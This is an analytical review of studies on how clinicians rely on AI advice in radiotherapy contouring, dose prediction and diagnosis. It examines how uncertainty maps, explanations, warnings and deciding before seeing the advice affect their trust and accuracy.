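Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, gave oncologists at a Swedish hospital a colour map of the uncertainty in outlines drawn by contouring software. The team trained ten versions of the software and coloured each small block of the scan by how much the versions' results differed, from blue for a little to red for a lot. Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years' contouring experience first corrected outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients without the map. At least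 four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again with the map laid over the scan.

Three of the oncologists worked faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes, from 7 to 6 and from 6 to 4. The fourth only estimated the time. In the parts of the prostate scans where the map showed least uncertainty, the group changed half as many blocks as before. There was no clear trend for the rectum. Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to draw attention to the uncertain areas, but its main effect was to reassure the oncologists about the rest.

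Reliance on the software therefore varied with the map, but the study cannot show whether the map correctly marked the software's errors. The team had no independent reference outline and measured edits against the software's own. In one patient, an oncologist's first corrected prostate outline had a Dice overlap of 0.91 with the software's outline, and the second, made with the map, had an overlap of 0.98. Either the first set of edits was largely unnecessary or the second left errors in place.

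Any two of the ten versions also shared about 89% of their training patients. If all ten leave out the same strip of prostate, the map will show little uncertainty there. The oncologists raised the related concern that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region.

Some of the change may not be due to the map, because everyone used it second, when the task was familiar, and the team did not measure how much an oncologist's edits vary between two sessions without it. The oncologists' opinions also predicted their behaviour poorly. Three of them found the map helpful, but the one who did not had the largest change in ratings. With the map, the group as a whole edited less but was slightly less confident in its prostate outlines.

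### How a contour change affects the dose

An uncertainty map shows where an outline may be wrong, but not whether the error would matter to the patient. Overlap measures don't reliably show this either. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring*, a 2024 study of head and neck organs, found only a moderate correlation between the size of an edit and the change in dose. The organ's distance from the target also mattered, and two outlines of the same organ could overlap well and still give different doses.

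Experts find these effects hard to judge by eye. In Kamath's *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections*, four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists assessed 54 altered target outlines from 14 patients with glioblastoma. When an alteration made no meaningful difference to the dose, they wrongly called it worse 46% of the time. None identified the alterations that improved the dose. Agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. A deep learning model that predicts the dose from the outlines estimated the effects more accurately and took only seconds.

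These mistakes were on the cautious side, so they probably lead clinicians to spend time on harmless differences. Displaying the predicted dose could help them spend that time on the errors that matter. However, one of the papers behind Kamath's summary concerns the dose to organs at risk, and by that measure alone, a target outline that omits part of the tumour may look like an improvement. An oncologist would also need to see how much of her intended target would be underdosed.

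Dose predictions can also reproduce a hospital's planning habits. *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022) describes a program that checks head and neck plans by predicting the dose each organ should receive. It flags an organ when the plan differs from the prediction by a set amount, such as 2 Gy. Its developers acknowledge that the predictions are only as good as the plans used for training, and suggest retraining the program on plans that better spare the oesophagus. They also compared it with three physicians, who unexpectedly disagreed on most organs, with 83% of the organs that any physician flagged being flagged by only one.

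How much a dose display could help also depends on how often contour errors change the dose. A 2025 review, *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy*, found only eight studies that had checked this, and none reported a clinically significant difference between automatic and manual contours. If that holds more widely, reviewers could safely ignore most small discrepancies but would still have to find the rare dangerous ones.

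None of this work tested whether clinicians correct outlines better when they can see the dose. Showing the dose is still promising, because a predicted dose can reveal some of an error's consequences, which the reviewer could not see on the scan, and a physicist can check the prediction with a full calculation.

### What explanations do to belief

Many developers try to earn clinicians' trust by having a model give reasons for its advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 257 medical students, whom the paper often calls physicians, at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five medicines was best, dividing 100 percentage points among the options before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. A random half of the students also saw the model's reasoning. The advice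 was right about 73% of the time.

Khanna and colleagues compared the students with an ideal reasoner who knows how accurate the AI is. Suppose a student gives medicine B a 30% chance before the AI recommends it. If B is right, the AI will recommend it 73% of the time. If another medicine is right, the AI will recommend B only 6.75% of the time, assuming its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong options (27% ÷ 4). The recommendation is therefore 10.8 times as likely if B is right. The student's odds should rise from 30:70 to 324:70, a probability of 82%.

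Running the same calculation backwards shows how accurate a student seems to think the AI is. A student who moves from 30% to 85% has behaved as if the AI were right 77% of the time. (The paper gives about 85% for this example, which does not match its formula.) On average, students who saw explanations behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when its advice was wrong.

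To account for this, the theory adds another multiplier, which is larger when the explanation seems more convincing. It assumes that a language model's reasons are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, so the multiplier inflates belief in both. But explanations caused only part of the excess trust. Students who saw no explanation already behaved as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong.

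The most revealing results concern the students whose first answer needed correcting and those whose first answer was worth keeping.

| Points on the correct medicine after the advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |

The first row roughly corresponds to *a* and the second to 1 − *b*, although the students divided points rather than switching answers. On that reading, explanations raised *a* from 0.75 to 0.88 and *b* from 0.64 to 0.79. The gap between them stayed at about 0.10, so the students followed the AI more but were no better at telling when they should follow it.

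Explanations still raised overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, because the AI was better than the students, who had scored 62% in a preliminary test. The best-performing group reached 72.1%, slightly below what they would have scored by always following the AI. Explanations helped by moving students closer to always following it, which would lower the accuracy of a specialist who is better than the model. There was a hint of this harm among students who knew more than most but were less confident. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced the share of points they gave the correct medicine from 22.4% to 10.0%, and their small gain when it was right did not quite offset that loss.

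Half of the students saw the AI's two most likely answers with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that this format made explanations more harmful, because explaining wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities did better than the others when the AI was wrong, with or without an explanation, and worse when it was right. In this experiment, probabilities mainly lowered trust in the AI, and explanations mainly raised it.

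Explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' performance with AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of the 13 that measured this effect, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Explanations made participants more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies and reduced their trust in wrong advice in two others.

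*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), covers 140 studies, some of them small. Of the 53 that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported that some formats added mental effort or caused overreliance. In one of the more encouraging experiments, which tested both right and wrong advice, explanations improved clinicians' overall score for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. As with other combined scores, the gain may have come only from accepting more right advice.

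### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A warning is much easier to provide than an explanation. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on people who were not clinicians. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures and was wrong about ten, always those with the same mix of cells. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

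The first experiment used 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither statement. The second and third experiments recruited participants online and used a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The table gives error rates for the kind of picture that the AI mislabelled. For the first experiment, "warned" means the students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong.

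| Experiment | Phase | Warned | Not warned | Never had AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | With AI | 13% | 29% | – |
| 1 | AI removed | 7% | 19% | – |
| 2 | With AI | 17% | 30% | – |
| 2 | AI removed | 14% | 28% | – |
| 3 | With AI | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| 3 | AI removed | 15% | 24% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the warning appears to have helped participants tell when the AI was right or wrong. Warned participants made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and did about as well as the others when it was right. But in the third experiment, which repeated the second with more people, the warning gave almost no protection while the AI was on. Both groups that used the AI made far more errors than people who worked alone.

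Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still helped after the AI was removed, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The advice about wording is similarly uncertain. Students who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of the mislabelled pictures. This rate was between those of the other two groups, and it did not differ significantly from the rate for students who read "20% wrong".

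A warning also had a good chance of working in this task, because participants who doubted the AI could look at the cells and see the right answer. An oncologist who doubts a suggested dose usually has nothing comparable to look at. In the myeloma experiment, physicians read a much more specific warning, that the training data contained no patients like theirs, and mostly kept following the model.

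### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested a more active prompt. Twenty physicians in Japan each read 20 medical histories, with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each, and had three minutes to suggest up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians were also prompted to decide whether the AI's list included the correct diagnosis, which it did in half of the cases.

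The prompt did not help. Physicians who saw it were right in 41.5% of cases and those who did not were right in 46%, a difference that chance could explain. The team designed the study to detect a 15-point improvement, so it could have missed a smaller one.

The question may have done so little because physicians usually answered that the AI's list included the correct diagnosis. They were right 87% of the time when the diagnosis was on the list, but noticed only 36% of the time when it was missing. They could still tell the two kinds of list apart to some extent. Afterwards, the prompted group estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the other group estimated it at 45%. This difference was not statistically significant either, but it gives no sign that the question made physicians more sceptical.

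Sakamoto and colleagues report that physicians were more accurate when they had judged the AI's list of diagnoses correctly (54.5% compared with 20.8%). Most of the correct judgements came from cases where the answer was on the list, which made the right diagnosis easier to give, so the difference does not show that judging the AI better leads to better diagnoses. The prompt asked physicians to assess the AI's reliability without giving them any new information about it.

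### Deciding before seeing the advice

Strong and colleagues recommend that systems encourage clinicians to reason independently before they see the software's advice. In the simplest design, the clinician has to enter her own decision first. Other designs make her wait for the advice or ask for it. All of them are meant to keep the advice from anchoring her judgement before she has thought about the patient.

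Writing down a decision before seeing advice does not guarantee that a clinician will keep to it. Every student in Khanna and colleagues' experiment gave an answer first. Even when the advice came without explanations, students who had been right left only about 36% of their points on the correct medicine after seeing wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so the students might have done even worse without answering first.

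The closest evidence from cancer treatment has the same gap. All the clinicians who tested the dose recommender ARCliDS entered a dose before they saw its advice, and then left about half of their doses unchanged. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, the study cannot show whether deciding first protected them. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians did better when the advice came first. That could happen if the AI is more accurate than the clinicians and they follow it more when they see it early. If so, showing the advice first would do harm with a weaker model.

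Deciding first also takes time. If a team with 40 patients to discuss spent an extra 30 seconds on each to record a decision before seeing the model's, the meeting would run 20 minutes longer. The delay is greater in contouring, where the software is useful mainly because it saves drawing outlines by hand. An oncologist who drew every structure first would lose most of that benefit. She could save time by drawing only the target, or only a few slices near the organs most at risk, but she might then miss errors elsewhere.

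Recording clinicians' first decisions also lets a hospital see how often advice changes their minds and, for cases with a trustworthy reference answer, calculate *a* and *b*. The hospital could do this for a sample of patients without slowing down every case.

### Training, experience and feedback

Strong and colleagues found that 35 of their 140 studies named training as a condition for using AI well. When clinicians were trained on a particular tool, its explanations and its uncertainty, studies reported better diagnosis and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. General knowledge of AI looks less useful. In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, educational sessions did not change trust, and knowing more about AI either did not affect performance or harmed it. Even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

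Jackson and colleagues' studies examined experience more often than any other factor. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts tended to trust AI less, and in two studies they were less likely to follow wrong advice. This caution helps experts who are already better than the model, but it also means they gain less when the model is right.

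In 10 of 11 studies on the question, clinicians' attitudes to AI predicted how often they accepted its advice. Among the physicians who treated patients with an invented disease, however, opinions of AI had no clear effect on the doses they gave. Even where attitudes do predict acceptance, making clinicians more sceptical of AI in general may lead them to reject good advice along with bad.

Few of the reviewed studies were designed to separate these effects. Of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review, 26 concerned treatment. Fifty-seven measured trust, 41 of them by asking participants about it, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's reliability. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 36 of the 45 studies concerned diagnosis and three concerned prescribing. Only two took place in real clinics, and only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time.

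Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on their use of AI, although people normally adjust their trust in a technology as they see how it performs. The cancer centre in Cyprus gave similar feedback when it showed four radiographers how little they were editing, and one of them edited far more afterwards. To test whether such feedback helps reviewers tell good outlines from bad ones, a department could insert known errors into some outlines before and after giving the feedback, then count both the errors that reviewers correct and the good outlines that they change needlessly.
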